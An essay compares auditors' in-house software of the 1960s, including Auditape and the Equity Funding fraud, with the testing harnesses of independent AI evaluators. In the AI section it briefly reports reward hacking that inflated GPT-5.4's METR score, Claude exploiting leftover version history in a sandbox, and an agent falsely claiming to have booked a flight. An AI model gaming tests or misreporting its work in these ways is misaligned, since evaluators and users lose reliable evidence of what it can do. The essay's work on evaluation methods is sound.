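# Auditors' own software in the 1960s and the testing tools of independent AI evaluators

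## What is a test harness, and why does it matter who built it?

An independent AI evaluator is a body outside the company that built a model, such as a government institute or a non-profit, that tests what the model can do and whether its safeguards hold. The company, called the developer, usually runs the model on computers it controls, so the evaluator sends requests and gets answers back. Producing a published result from these exchanges takes a good deal of software. Part of that software is the harness, which consists of the prompts, tools, control loop, memory and retries that let a model carry out a task instead of only answering a question. Some researchers call it a scaffold. The evaluation infrastructure is everything a test depends on, including the harness, the tasks, the computing power and the access to the model.

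Evaluators can write this software themselves, share it with one another, or use the developer's setup. The question is whether they need their own tools to reach findings that outsiders can trust, and if so, for which parts of a test. Auditors faced a similar choice in the 1960s, when their clients' accounts moved onto computers and accounting firms wrote programs such as Auditape to read the files directly instead of relying on reports printed by the client's programs. That history is long enough to show what such tools caught and what auditors who owned them still had to take on trust from the client.

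### One test from start to finish

Early tests of language models hardly needed a harness. The evaluator asked a question, the model answered, and a person or a program graded the answer. Newer models use tools and keep track of their work over many steps, and OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) concludes that performance therefore now depends on the setup around the model as well as on the model.

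*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes an invented test in which an AI agent (a model working through a harness) has to repair a login system that lets people in when they leave the password field empty. The test infrastructure first loads the task, which consists of a written description, the faulty code and the criteria for success. It also opens a fresh sandbox, an isolated computer environment where the agent can change files without affecting anything outside.

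The harness then sends the model the description and a list of tools it may use for reading files, editing them and running tests. A language model only produces text, so it cannot open a file itself, but it can write a request to open one. The harness finds the request in the model's reply, carries it out in the sandbox and adds the result to the next prompt. The model may read the code, request an edit, receive an error message and try again. This loop runs until the model reports that the job is done or uses up its budget, which the evaluator may set in time, money, turns or tokens (the word fragments that models read and write).

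Meanwhile the infrastructure records each prompt, reply and tool result in a transcript. When the run ends, a scorer determines whether the agent did the task. In the login example, the scorer tries an empty password and one with no value, checks whether the repaired system rejects both, and looks in the security log for a blocked attempt. A second model can grade the quality of the code against written criteria. A well-designed scorer checks the state of the sandbox rather than relying on the agent's account of it because, as Anthropic points out, an agent may report that it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation.

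The same model can pass a task once and fail it the next time, so evaluators repeat each task and pool the results. Someone also has to choose how to pool them. An agent that succeeds in 75% of its attempts has about a 42% chance of passing three times out of three, which is the relevant figure for a customer who needs reliability. Its chance of passing at least once in three attempts is over 98%, which is the relevant figure if an attacker can keep trying.

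### The layers, and how each can go wrong

A different party could supply each part of this process.

| Layer | Who could supply it | What a careless or interested supplier could distort |
|---|---|---|
| Model access | The developer; anyone with enough computing power, if the model's weights are public | The version under test, which may differ from the one on sale or refuse tasks it could do |
| Harness | Evaluator, developer or an open-source project | Apparent ability: without memory or retries, a capable model can look weak |
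| Tasks | Evaluator, developer, contractors or a public benchmark | Difficulty: some tasks may have no solution, and others may have leaked into the training data |
| Sandbox | Evaluator, developer or a cloud company | Working conditions: leftover files can give answers away, and too little memory can crash a run |
| Scorer | Evaluator or developer, using programs, models or human experts | The verdict: rigid formats reject right answers, and loose checks reward shortcuts |
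| Transcripts | Whoever runs the harness; the developer, for records of the model's intermediate reasoning | The evidence: gaps hide cheating and software faults alike |
| Analysis | Evaluator or developer | The headline number: which runs count, how many attempts, which earlier model to compare with |

Anthropic calls the software that runs the whole test an "evaluation harness" and the software around the model an "agent harness". OpenAI uses "harness" only for the software around the model. This narrower use is helpful because an evaluator can own the scorer and the sandbox but borrow the harness. In its official guidance on good practice for automated tests, the international network NAAIMES (2026) left out tests of agents, saying that scaffold design and sandbox configuration raise further problems of method.

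The way a model is tested can greatly affect its score. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark that asks agents to reproduce the results of published research. An Anthropic researcher then found that the scorer rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…", that some task descriptions were ambiguous, and that other tasks had a random element that made an exact match impossible. With those faults fixed and a less restrictive harness, the same model scored 95%. Because the harness and the scoring changed together, nobody can tell from the two scores how much each contributed.

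Sandboxes have also misled people in the other direction. In some of Anthropic's internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the version history left by earlier attempts. The token budget affects scores too. OpenAI reports that when the UK's AI Security Institute raised the budget in a test of hacking ability from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the top of the range. A score from the smaller budget would have been accurate for that budget, but a poor guide to what a patient attacker could get out of the model.

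Tools that evaluators build themselves are no less prone to error. METR, a non-profit evaluator, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long a skilled human would take. According to Anthropic, METR found that several of its tasks instructed the agent to reach a stated score, but the scorer required it to exceed that score. As a result, models that followed the instruction lost marks and did worse than models that ignored it.

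Reading the transcripts changed METR's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Counting all the model's apparent successes would have given it a time horizon of roughly 13 hours. Human reviewers found that some of them came from reward hacking, which means getting a high score by a shortcut the test's author did not intend. Once METR stopped counting those, the estimate fell to about 6 hours, as OpenAI itself recounts.

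No one has shown that any of these mistakes was deliberate. Self-interest probably has more influence on which mistakes people look for. An Anthropic employee found the faults that were lowering an Anthropic model's score, and an outside evaluator found the shortcuts that were inflating an OpenAI model's score. Two cases don't establish a pattern, but developers have a clear incentive to look for faults that lower their own scores. They don't always benefit from a high score, though. A strong programming result helps to sell a model, but a strong result in a test of hacking or weapons knowledge can bring obligations. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose member firms develop the most advanced models, explains that a model which crosses a danger threshold triggers requirements for further safeguards under the companies' own frameworks.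 A developer would therefore benefit from a weak harness in that kind of test.

### Who the evaluators are

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body first called the AI Safety Institute, has built up its testing team since November 2023. Its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* lists misuse in chemistry, biology and cyberattack among its subjects, as well as autonomous behaviour and the strength of safeguards. The institute writes its tests in Inspect, an open-source framework it created. METR focuses on how far models can work on their own, including on AI research. Apollo Research looks for scheming, which its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) defines as models covertly subverting their developers in pursuit of unintended goals.

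The American counterpart of the UK institute is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It tests models and drafts guidance. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* sought comment on its draft practices for automated benchmark tests until March 2026. The centre's budget of $10 million a year is about one-eighth of the UK institute's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story which adds that the centre has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. An evaluator that is independent of developers can still be under pressure from others. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the government had asked CAISSI's officials to report informally to a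 White House office.

These bodies used to do much of their work from outside the company. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) says that until recently external tests often covered only the final version of a model, shortly before release, although some serious risks can arise while the company is still using a model internally. In September 2026 the heads of several developers promised to let evaluators in. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes embedded evaluators as working inside the company with access comparable to an employee's, so they can watch training and talk to staff. By mid-October METR had begun to receive such access at Anthropic. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including Apollo Research and METR, but the commentator Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat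 Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), judges that these fall short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had pledged.

Embedding an evaluator inside a company lets it see more, but also makes the choice of tools more pressing, because the company's harness, computers and logs are close at hand and may be the easiest to use. Most discussion of independence concerns money and control. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks that developers neither own nor govern the evaluators, that payment not depend on the findings, and that evaluators keep full editorial control. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) goes a little further and rules out operational as well as financial dependence. Relying on a developer's test software seems to be a form of operational dependence, since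 an evaluator that takes no money from the developer could still be unable to run a single test without its engineers.

Good tools would not remove every such dependence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could share its highest-level conclusions and disclose that the redactions existed, but readers cannot check most of the evidence behind those conclusions, no matter whose software produced it.

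### Confirming a result, or testing the claim another way

How much an evaluator needs its own tools depends on what it has set out to do. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes confirmatory assessments, which examine how a developer carried out its tests and whether the evidence supports its conclusions, from robustness assessments, which test the same safety claim by different methods. (Outsiders may also simply lend a developer expertise or staff it lacks, which the Forum calls supplementation.)

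Suppose a developer reports that its model falls just short of a threshold for dangerous ability in autonomous AI research. To confirm this, an evaluator can rerun the developer's tests, ideally with nearly the same model, the exact prompts and the scoring rules. The Forum acknowledges that these are often hard to get, and that companies cannot securely share some of the infrastructure. An evaluator that used its own harness and got a different result would not know whether the cause was an error by the developer or a difference between the harnesses. But rerunning the developer's code unchanged would repeat any error caused by a fault in the scorer. Rebuilding the test from the developer's written procedure is a sensible compromise, and the Forum notes that errors in the original may emerge when outsiders follow the documented steps.

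Other confirmatory work needs no test software. A reviewer can read the design of a biology test and ask whether it measures the ability to make a weapon or only knowledge of microbiology. They can also trace the argument from the test results to the decision to release the model. However, this kind of review will miss a fault that appears only when the test runs.

A robustness assessment of the same claim starts from the question of whether the model can do AI research by itself, rather than from the developer's test. The evaluator uses methods that the Frontier Model Forum describes as "developed and selected at the discretion of the assessor". Separate tools are most useful here. Agreement between two tests is strong evidence if they use different tasks, harnesses and scorers, but if both ran on the developer's harness, one fault in it could have skewed both results the same way.

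Different tools are not always better, though. The Forum warns that outside evaluators' methods vary in quality, and although its members are the companies under test, the warning is fair. An evaluator with a poor harness may fail to draw out an ability the model has, and then report that a danger is absent. OpenAI asks evaluators of its models to run at least a baseline through Codex, its own coding agent. This guards against that mistake but puts the developer's software back into the test.

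## Why did auditors write their own software in the 1960s, and how did it work?

An outside auditor examines a company's accounts and gives an opinion on whether its financial statements present its position fairly. When clerks kept the accounts on paper, the auditor could do most of this by reading. A sale left an invoice, a line in a journal and an entry in the customer's account, and the auditor could follow it from one to the next. Accountants call this chain of references the audit trail.

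Computers moved parts of the audit trail onto punched cards, magnetic tape and disks, which nobody can read by eye. Most systems still printed enough journals and listings for auditors to work much as before, according to *Auditing & EDP* (Davis 1968), a guide to electronic data processing from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Companies wanted the printouts for their own purposes, such as answering customers' questions and tracing mistakes. But newer systems printed less, and Davis expected more of the trail to stay inside the computer.

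An auditor who needed data from a tape could use the client's own inquiry program, have the client print the whole file, or run a separate audit program. Printing a large file was expensive, and a raw "dump" was very hard to read. With an inquiry or a printout, the client's software also determined what the auditor saw. Davis thought special audit programs were perhaps the best way to get information out of large files.

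### Around the computer and through it

The National Bureau of Standards' *Features of Seven Audit Software Packages* (1977) defines two expressions auditors used for dealing with a client's computer. Working "around the computer" means examining the input and output but not the processing in between, while working "through the computer" means examining the processing too.

To audit a payroll around the computer, the auditor works out the pay by hand from some time sheets and compares the answers with the printed payroll, without examining the program. Davis recommended this approach for simple systems with detailed printouts, where it had proved satisfactory and usually cheapest, but avoided the phrase "around the computer" because it suggested that the auditor could ignore the computer. Even an auditor who never touched the machine had to find out who could change the programs, whether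 anyone corrected rejected entries, and whether the totals that clerks worked out beforehand matched the computer's.

This approach misses any program error that doesn't affect the sampled output. It also gives weak evidence about the checks inside the program. If the list of rejected entries includes a time sheet for 200 hours in a week, the program evidently tests for impossible hours. But if nobody submitted such a time sheet that year, the auditor can't tell from the list whether the test exists.

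Some systems printed too little for the approach to work. Davis describes an insurance company whose program calculated the unearned premium (the part of the customer's payment that covered future time) on every policy each month. The company adjusted its ledger to match the total for all policies. The program printed only that total, so an auditor had no printed results for individual policies to check.

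Looking inside a program could reveal errors that were easy to miss in its output. In the talk *Auditing and EDP*, Petruzzelli (1966), a consultant at the accounting firm Haskins & Sells, described a client whose billing system seemed to be running well. The firm's reviewers examined the program and noticed that its sales tax table stopped at 3%, so the client had undercharged tax on every invoice to a state with a higher rate. An auditor working from printed invoices could also have found the error, but only by picking an invoice to one of those states and looking up the correct rate.

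Reading code soon became impractical. The National Bureau of Standards notes that a person can go line by line through a program of several hundred instructions, but not one of many tens of thousands. Auditors could instead run the program and see what it did. In the test data method, the auditor makes up transactions, works out the correct results in advance and runs the transactions through the client's program. One example of each type is enough, because the program treats all transactions of the same type alike.

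Davis recounts a test at a factory where 11,600 employees clocked in with plastic badges. The auditors made badges for fictitious employees, added matching records to the company's files, and entered 42 made-up transactions at the recording devices on the shop floor. In these transactions, one employee arrived late, another started a job without clocking in, and a night-shift worker turned up for the day shift. The foremen knew nothing about the test until they queried the odd entries on their attendance reports.

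The system handled all but two of the situations correctly. One failure came from outdated cards that someone had left in a rack. The other came from a programming error that made the program skip the last employee in the file whenever the second-to-last had an irregular entry. The auditors found this error only because their fictitious employees happened to be at the end of the file. Davis acknowledges that a test of this kind can easily miss such an error, since it can't cover every possible combination.

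The auditors prepared 196 transactions for the payroll programs at the same factory, taking many of them from tests the company's programmers had designed. Davis considered this the quickest way to build a set of tests, and it also showed the auditors what the company had failed to test or update. They still had to make sure the set covered everything they wanted to examine, and they added transactions of their own.

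Auditors could also use controlled reprocessing, which meant running real transactions through a copy of the client's program that they had tested and kept. This addressed a weakness of test data alone, which couldn't show whether the program tested was the one in use. At the insurance company, the auditors tested the premium program with made-up policies and obtained a duplicate. At the end of the year, they supervised while the company used that duplicate to calculate the balance-sheet figure.

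The software that accounting firms became known for in this field, such as Auditape, analysed the client's records and did not test the client's programs. An AI evaluator's harness gives invented tasks to the developer's system and observes the response, so it is more like the test data method than like Auditape. The closest equivalent of Auditape would be a tool for searching the developer's own logs.

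### Programs for a single client

A computer could take over any calculation or comparison if the auditor could state an exact rule for it. Davis lists checking additions and multiplications, comparing prices held in two different files, picking out old debts and drawing samples. Programs could also print confirmation requests, the letters in which auditors ask customers whether they owe the amount in the books. One firm designed a form that came off the printer as a letter already inside its envelope, along with a return envelope, a control copy and a second request in case the customer didn't reply.

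An auditor using a badly kept paper ledger would notice the gaps and the mess without trying. When the records were on tape, the auditor had to print everything or write a program to look for missing credit limits, unreasonable amounts and contradictory entries.

Early programs often served only one client. Petruzzelli described a company that held shares for investors in five mutual funds. The Securities and Exchange Commission required it to confirm all 95,000 to 100,000 accounts with a balance of unissued shares. The computer printed the requests on cards with control numbers, kept a matching record on tape, and used it to sort the replies into lists of disagreements, undeliverable letters and accounts still unconfirmed. About 40,000 investors needed a second request.

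For a manufacturer, the firm used programs to sample the amounts customers owed and to pick out parts with unusually high or low profits. The manufacturer later asked for copies to use itself. But Petruzzelli warned the audience that each program suited a specific client with a specific computer, and that it would be wrong to suggest the programs could be used generally.

### Three ways to get a program

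According to Davis, auditors who needed a program to examine records could use one the client had written, adapt a generalized one, or have one written for the audit.

Clients often had suitable programs already, since a company also wants to know which customers are behind with their payments and which stock isn't selling. Before relying on such a program, the auditor had to be sure that it did the right analysis correctly and that the version tested was the version run. This could mean examining the company's controls over its programs, or taking control of a copy in four steps:

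1. The auditor makes a separate copy. Davis advises starting from the version the programmers wrote and translating it into machine code again, because a direct copy of the running program might contain changes that nobody had documented. The auditor also obtains the operating instructions and checks them for changes well before the run.
2. The auditor tests the copy, by having an expert review the code or by using test data. Running the tests independently also gives the auditor practice in operating the program.
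3. The auditor obtains the records, usually a copy of the client's file as it stood at the end of the period under audit.
4. The auditor is present when the program runs.

Davis therefore did not object in principle to an auditor using software written by the company under audit, as long as the auditor had tested the program and controlled the copy. By the same standard, an AI evaluator could use a developer's harness, but only after examining it, testing it and taking control of the version used.

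The client's staff could help write even a program made specially for the audit. Someone else could write the code, but the auditor set the objective, planned or supervised the flow of data, reviewed the logic, took charge of testing and kept control of the finished copy. If the accounting firm had no programmer, Davis suggested hiring one from outside or borrowing one from the client. The client's programmer would know the installation, but should not be the person who had written the program that processed the data under audit. Davis thought borrowing was probably unsuitable if the client had only one programmer or weak internal controls.

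Davis ranks generalized routines as probably the cheapest of the three, followed by a tested and controlled client program, and then a program written for one audit. This ranking makes sense because a firm can spread the cost of a generalized program over many audits, but it has to copy and test each client's program separately. For a program written for one audit, the firm has to do the design as well as the testing.

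### Why one program could not easily serve every client

Many audit tasks hardly changed from one company to the next, which made a general program attractive, but the computers differed a great deal. Davis explains that a program in machine code for one manufacturer's equipment generally wouldn't run on another's, and that even models from the same manufacturer had often been incompatible. Two companies with the same model could also have different equipment attached to it, and a program that read records from tape probably couldn't read them from a disk as well.

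COBOL, a business programming language meant to work on different machines, solved only part of the problem. Programmers still had to rewrite the sections describing the equipment and the data for each use, and manufacturers' versions of the language were not fully compatible. About half of business computer installations didn't have enough storage to use COBOL. Even companies with identical machines and the same language arranged their records differently.

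Davis expected some of these difficulties to ease, because a few families of computers were coming to dominate the market and manufacturers were making newer machines compatible with older ones. In the meantime, auditors could proceed in two ways. In the brokerage industry, they used a small conversion program for each type of computer to copy a client's files onto tape in a standard format. A single audit program could then check margin calculations and prepare confirmations for any broker. Haskins & Sells took the other approach with Auditape, limiting the package to a group of compatible computers and letting the auditor describe each client's records to it.

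### How Auditape worked

Haskins & Sells, a forerunner of Deloitte, developed Auditape in 1965 for its own audits, according to the National Bureau of Standards. It later adapted the system based on its own experience and clients' comments, and offered it to outsiders. Davis described it in 1968 as available for general use. By 1977 Auditape had around 600 users, including city, state and federal agencies. Users paid between $100 and $1,200 a year, depending on how much they used it.

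*Generalized Computer-Audit Programs* (Porter, 1969) describes the main part of the system, the "auditape", as a series of ready-made routines in machine language. It came with specification sheets for the auditor, an instruction sheet for the computer operators and a manual. The auditor could use the same routines on many kinds of records without knowing a programming language or having any special knowledge of computers.

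In an invented example, a wholesaler keeps its receivables, the money its customers owe, on magnetic tape. The record for customer 101 is a row of digits, 10112400001500000, and nothing on the tape shows where one item ends and the next begins. According to the wholesaler's documentation, the first three digits are the account number, the next seven are the balance and the last seven are the credit limit, both in cents. Customer 101 therefore owes $12,400 and has a limit of $15,000. The auditor enters this layout on a form, along with the code that marks a negative balance.

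The whole file, in readable form, has eight records:

| Account | Balance | Credit limit |
|---|---:|---:|
| 101 | $12,400 | $15,000 |
| 102 | $860 | $1,000 |
| 103 | $3,150 | $2,500 |
| 104 | −$240 | $1,000 |
| 105 | $1,975 | blank |
| 106 | $18,600 | $20,000 |
| 107 | $540 | $1,000 |
| 108 | $2,315 | $3,000 |

The auditor then fills in instructions for the routines to count the records, add up the balances, and list any account that is over its limit, has no limit or has a balance below zero. For confirmation letters, the instructions are to select every balance of $10,000 or more, plus every third account among the rest, starting with the first. An operator punches these instructions onto cards, the computer reads the cards, and the routines work through the file.

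The printout gives a count of eight records and a total of $39,600. It lists account 103 as over its limit, 105 as having no limit and 104 as having a negative balance, meaning the wholesaler owes that customer money. The sample consists of accounts 101 and 106, which are large, and 102 and 105 from the rest. Letters to these four customers would cover about 85% of the total.

Suppose the wholesaler's general ledger, which summarises its accounts, shows receivables of $41,600. The program has revealed a difference of $2,000, but the auditor still has to find out why. In a real case that Petruzzelli mentions, a client had moved its receivables to tape without comparing the customers' balances with the ledger, and reviewers later found that the two differed by a quarter of a million dollars.

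Filling in the forms would hardly be worth the trouble for eight records, but the same forms would do for 80,000. The auditor would still need the confirmation letters, because the other tests only compare the client's records with each other and the letters bring in evidence from people outside the company.

### Stringer, and the rival packages

The role of Kenneth Stringer, a Haskins & Sells partner, is harder to establish. Tucker (1994) credits him with the statistical sampling plan that the firm adopted in 1962. The American Accounting Association's *Kenneth Wilson Stringer*, a biography for its Accounting Hall of Fame, adds that he belonged to the American Institute's first committee on auditing computer records, but doesn't mention Auditape. His work on sampling probably influenced Auditape, since drawing samples was one of the program's main jobs, but that doesn't show he designed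 it.

Stringer and Porter also served on the task force that produced Davis's book, which uses Auditape as its example of a generalized system. Porter called Auditape the best and most promising system of its kind. Some of the early praise therefore came from a small group that included a partner in the firm selling it.

A master's thesis from outside that circle, *A comparative analysis of Haskins & Sells' "Auditape"* (Adams, 1972), was also favourable to Auditape. It recounts how the large American accounting firms each developed a system independently during the 1960s, and compares Auditape with System 2170, from Peat, Marwick, Mitchell & Co., and Audassist, from Alexander Grant & Company. Adams generally ranked Auditape first because of its sophisticated statistical routines and decentralised organisation. The other two systems were better at letting auditors describe what they wanted,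 because they offered a flexible language while Auditape relied on a checklist. A checklist is easier for a beginner, but the auditor can only ask for what its designers included.

### When the computer saved work

Davis describes two audits in enough detail to compare the hours. Each firm wrote its programs for a single client, so the hours include the heavy start-up work that a package such as Auditape was meant to reduce.

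| | Receivables at a medium-sized manufacturer | Finished stock at a specialty metals company |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the file | 6,000 accounts | 11,000 items |
| Hours a year by hand | About 50 | About 110 |
| Hours in the first year by computer | 150 | 100 |
| Hours in later years by computer | 150 in the second year | 10 a year (estimate) |

The receivables program was not worth the time it took. Over two years, the auditors spent 300 hours on work that would have taken about 100 by hand. A few customers owed most of the money, so the auditors had been able to verify 80 to 90% of the total value manually with only 50 to 75 confirmations. The program examined thousands of small accounts that needed very little attention. It somewhat improved how the auditors selected accounts and analysed the file, but Davis says it "overaudited" the small accounts and doubts it could ever take fewer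 hours than the manual method.

The inventory program saved a little time in its first year, even counting the time spent writing it. If the estimate of 10 hours for later years was right, three years of audits would have taken 120 hours by computer and 330 by hand. The tests were simple but tedious, and the file was large.

The program also checked more for the hours spent. The auditors had checked only samples by hand, but the program checked all 11,000 items for missing costs, impossible locations, costs that had changed by more than 30%, and goods that had not sold all year. To test whether items were worth what they had cost, the auditors had previously adjusted catalogue prices for discounts and compared a sample of them with invoices. The program improved this test by calculating each item's price from actual sales, and it found products selling at or below cost without management's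 knowledge.

Davis doesn't treat complete coverage as valuable in itself. An auditor rarely needs to check every item in an inventory to be confident enough to give an opinion. Complete coverage was worth having at the metals company because it cost almost nothing extra once the program existed, but the auditors at the other manufacturer paid heavily for coverage they didn't need.

The inventory auditors also relied on the client, even though they owned their audit programs. They ran the programs on the client's computer. Between the two main programs, they used the client's sorting program but kept control of the cards containing its instructions. They used another of the client's programs to print some of the results. Before running their own programs, they had examined the client's controls and tested its inventory programs.

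### The reasons auditors gave

The most common reasons given for writing audit software are the volume and tedium of the work. Petruzzelli addressed part of the talk to auditors "anxious to escape the drudgery" of adding columns and examining transactions. Few firms would have wanted to prepare 100,000 confirmations by hand. Davis adds that people make mistakes when checking is monotonous, so a program could be more reliable as well as faster.

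Auditors could read a client's records without writing software, because the client could always print them. Davis therefore tells auditors to judge whether a program is worthwhile by comparing the time needed to develop it with the time needed to audit the records some other way.

Independence mattered less in auditors' decision to write their own programs than the later comparison with AI might suggest. Neither Davis nor Petruzzelli presents avoiding the client's software as the main reason. Davis does insist on testing programs, controlling copies and keeping programmers from helping to audit their own work, so the danger of relying on the client was well understood. But these precautions also applied to borrowed programs, and a firm could follow them without writing its own software.

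In 1977, twelve years after Haskins & Sells developed Auditape, the National Bureau of Standards warned that auditors who depended on computer specialists could lose their independence, and that the quality of the audit could suffer seriously. Packages with simple forms reduced that dependence because an auditor no longer needed a programmer for every client. But an auditor who couldn't read the routines still had to trust the people who had written them, even if those people now worked for the auditor's own firm.

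## What could the auditors' own software not catch, and what became of it?

Auditape could add up a client's file and list the odd accounts in it, but the client supplied the tape. The program couldn't find a debt that was missing from the tape, and it counted a made-up customer along with the rest. Test data could show only that a client's program worked on the day of the test, but the accounts covered a whole year, and the client might have run another version for part of it.

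An honest client could still hand over the wrong tape. In *Deficiencies in HUD's Computer Tape Library* (1977), the General Accounting Office, which audited federal agencies for Congress, reported that roughly 1,000 of the 26,000 tapes at the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) may have gone missing. It also reported that librarians had difficulty finding thousands of tapes because of problems in identifying them. An auditor could often catch an incomplete tape by comparing its total with the general ledger, but the comparison proved little if someone had falsified both.

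### Was the tested program the one in use?

Davis held that a test supports conclusions about a client's processing "if and only if" the auditor is sure that the client used the program tested. Auditors could start by making sure they had the current version. At the factory where auditors clocked in with fictitious employees' badges, they gave no warning before asking the program librarian, who kept the tapes, for the payroll programs. They traced the serial numbers on the reels to the library's release records and its log of each tape's use. They had already checked that the library was separate from the programmers, which made it harder to swap a tape.

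Davis also suggested asking the operators to leave a program in the computer after a normal run, so that the auditor could put test data through it at once. This suited programs that changed often. But both precautions only identified the version in use that day. (An AI evaluator who tests a model through the developer's service has a similar problem in knowing which model is answering.)

To cover the rest of the year, auditors could repeat the tests at intervals, but Davis thought this seldom practical for an outside firm. They could also rely on the client's controls over program changes, if they had independent evidence that the controls had worked. Surprise tests by the client's internal auditors could supply some of that evidence.

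Controlled reprocessing gave more direct evidence. The insurance company's auditors used it for the year-end figure, but auditors could also take a batch of transactions from earlier in the year, run it through their tested copy and compare the results with the client's originals. If the client had paid its staff in March with an altered program, the two payrolls would differ wherever the alteration had changed someone's pay. Davis considered this very effective in principle, but it took a good deal of skill, and someone had to copy the transaction files before the client reused the tapes. Outside auditors therefore often preferred other methods.

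Auditors who used test data also had to decide which records to run it on. Mixing made-up transactions with real ones, and applying them to real customers' or employees' records, tested the whole system under normal conditions. But the auditor then had to reverse the entries and correct the management reports, and Davis thought only an expert should try it. Keeping a few fictitious employees in the live file, as the auditors did when they found the error affecting the last employee by accident, avoided the reversals. However, auditors learned nothing this way about the state of the real employees' records, and Davis warned that data-processing staff might use the fictitious ones for fraud. Inexperienced auditors were better off working on a copy of the file, although this made the test less realistic.

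The factory's payroll programs did well on their 196 test transactions but needed stronger checks on incoming data in a few places. Even a program that passes every test can process false information. The payroll programs accepted the employees the auditors had invented, and would have accepted one invented by a dishonest clerk. Davis therefore told auditors to examine the source documents as well.

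### The fraud at Equity Funding

Equity Funding Corporation of America sold mutual-fund shares and life insurance as a package. A customer might buy $1,000 of shares, borrow $400 against them and use the loan to pay the first year's insurance premium, hoping the shares would earn more than the loan cost. The company's own stock rose above $80 a share in 1969. In March 1973, a former employee told insurance regulators and a financial analyst what was going on (Robertson, *Those daring young con men of equity funding*, 1973). The company filed for bankruptcy within a month.

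The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants appointed a committee to consider whether auditing standards needed to change. Its *Report of the Special Committee on Equity Funding* (1975) describes two main schemes, which Equity Funding's staff ran separately.

In one fraud, staff made false ledger entries from 1964 that inflated both the loans customers owed and the company's commission income. In the early years this took only one entry a month or a quarter and no computer, according to *How to audit a known fraud* (Grosman, 1976), an account by the Touche Ross partner who took charge of the audit after the collapse. By April 1973 the fictitious loans came to $62.3 million.

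In the other scheme, from 1969, the company's life insurance subsidiary invented policies and reinsured them. Other insurers paid cash for the policies in return for most of the later premiums. For a fictitious policy with a premium of $1,000, the subsidiary received about $800. The following year it owed the other insurer about $900 of the premium, with no customer to pay it, so it invented more policies to raise the money. By the end of 1972, about $2.1 billion of the $3.2 billion of life insurance on its books was fictitious.

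### How much did the computer do?

The AICPA committee preferred the term "computer-assisted fraud" to "computer fraud", the description in much of the publicity, because staff prepared the main false entries by hand and used the computer to produce supporting detail. In 1972, for example, they used it to rebuild the insurance subsidiary's journals and policy files for the entire year, spreading the fictitious policies over the months because a sudden batch would have looked suspicious. Clerks could have done the same on paper, but it would have taken an enormous amount of work.

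Popular accounts describe a larger role for the computer. *Nervous System*, an article from the consulting firm BRG, describes one program that generated fake policies and another that filtered them out of the data when auditors checked. Flory and Cooper (1976), in *Equity Funding*, had already reported that secret codes linked the fake policies, and that specially written programs used the codes to leave those policies out of selected printouts.

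Grosman confirms that the fictitious policies had special department numbers or billing codes. Robertson describes a "Department 99" that grew rapidly. The company attributed this growth to mail-order sales, although it never billed those customers. Records with such a code are easy to leave out of a listing, so someone may well have done it.

But Grosman found no "unusual programming", and the AICPA committee found no new or unique use of computers. Their evidence deserves more weight, because Grosman's team had worked through the files and the committee had interviewed the bankruptcy trustee's staff and some of the company's remaining employees. Flory and Cooper give no source for the special programs. They also describe $62 million of the overstated assets as bogus insurance policies, but the trustee's figures show these were loans.

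The story of the filter doesn't fit the purpose of the fraud very well either. The company wanted its auditors to accept a total that included the fake policies. A listing without them would have fallen about two-thirds short of that total, so it could have steered auditors towards genuine policies only if nobody added up the listing.

### A printout with missing digits

The better-documented trick concerned the loans. During the 1972 audit, the auditors needed a list of individual loans to support the ledger, but about 61% of the ledger balance did not correspond to any real loans. Staff had the computer list the genuine loans repeatedly until the list reached the required total. The printout omitted the borrowers' names and the first two digits of each five-digit loan number.

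According to Robertson, this turned about 20,000 customer accounts into 50,000. Three digits allow only 1,000 different endings, so even a list of only the real accounts in this form would have repeated each ending about 20 times on average. The padded list repeated each one about 50 times, but no single repetition looked wrong.

The auditors themselves picked 2,000 accounts from the printout to confirm with the customers, but they got the addresses from the company. Someone involved in the fraud got hold of the selection and ran it back through the computer to find the duplicates. Staff then replaced the names and addresses on those accounts with others, including those of friends who could be persuaded to confirm the balance.

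The company also claimed to own $24 million of bonds that didn't exist. It rented a Chicago office under a name similar to that of the bank supposedly holding them, and the auditors' request for confirmation went there. An Equity Funding officer apparently signed it and sent it back. In March 1973, state insurance examiners visited the real bank and learned that it had never held the bonds.

### Would the auditors' own software have helped?

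A program such as Auditape would probably have exposed the false loans. When Grosman's team examined the records after the collapse, the ledger showed about $108 million of loans, but the detailed computer file came to only $43 million. An auditor who had obtained and totaled that file earlier would have found a large gap in one run. If staff had padded the file as they had padded the printout, a search on the full account numbers would have revealed the duplicates.

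The AICPA committee advised auditors to prepare the list of loans under their own control, with names and full account numbers, and to reconcile it with the ledger. They could do this by hand, with programs designed for the purpose, or with the client's programs after reviewing and testing them. The auditors' control over the file and the running of the program therefore mattered more than who had written the program.

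Software would have been less help with the policies. Staff had put the fictitious policies in the same file as the genuine ones, so adding up the file would have given the inflated total. A program could have looked for policies without matching premium payments, or compared the insurance subsidiary's records with those of the sister company that sold the policies and held the loan records. Staff had not made the two companies' false records agree. But the auditor would have needed access to both companies' files, and the sister company settled its debts in lump sums that nobody could trace to individual policies.

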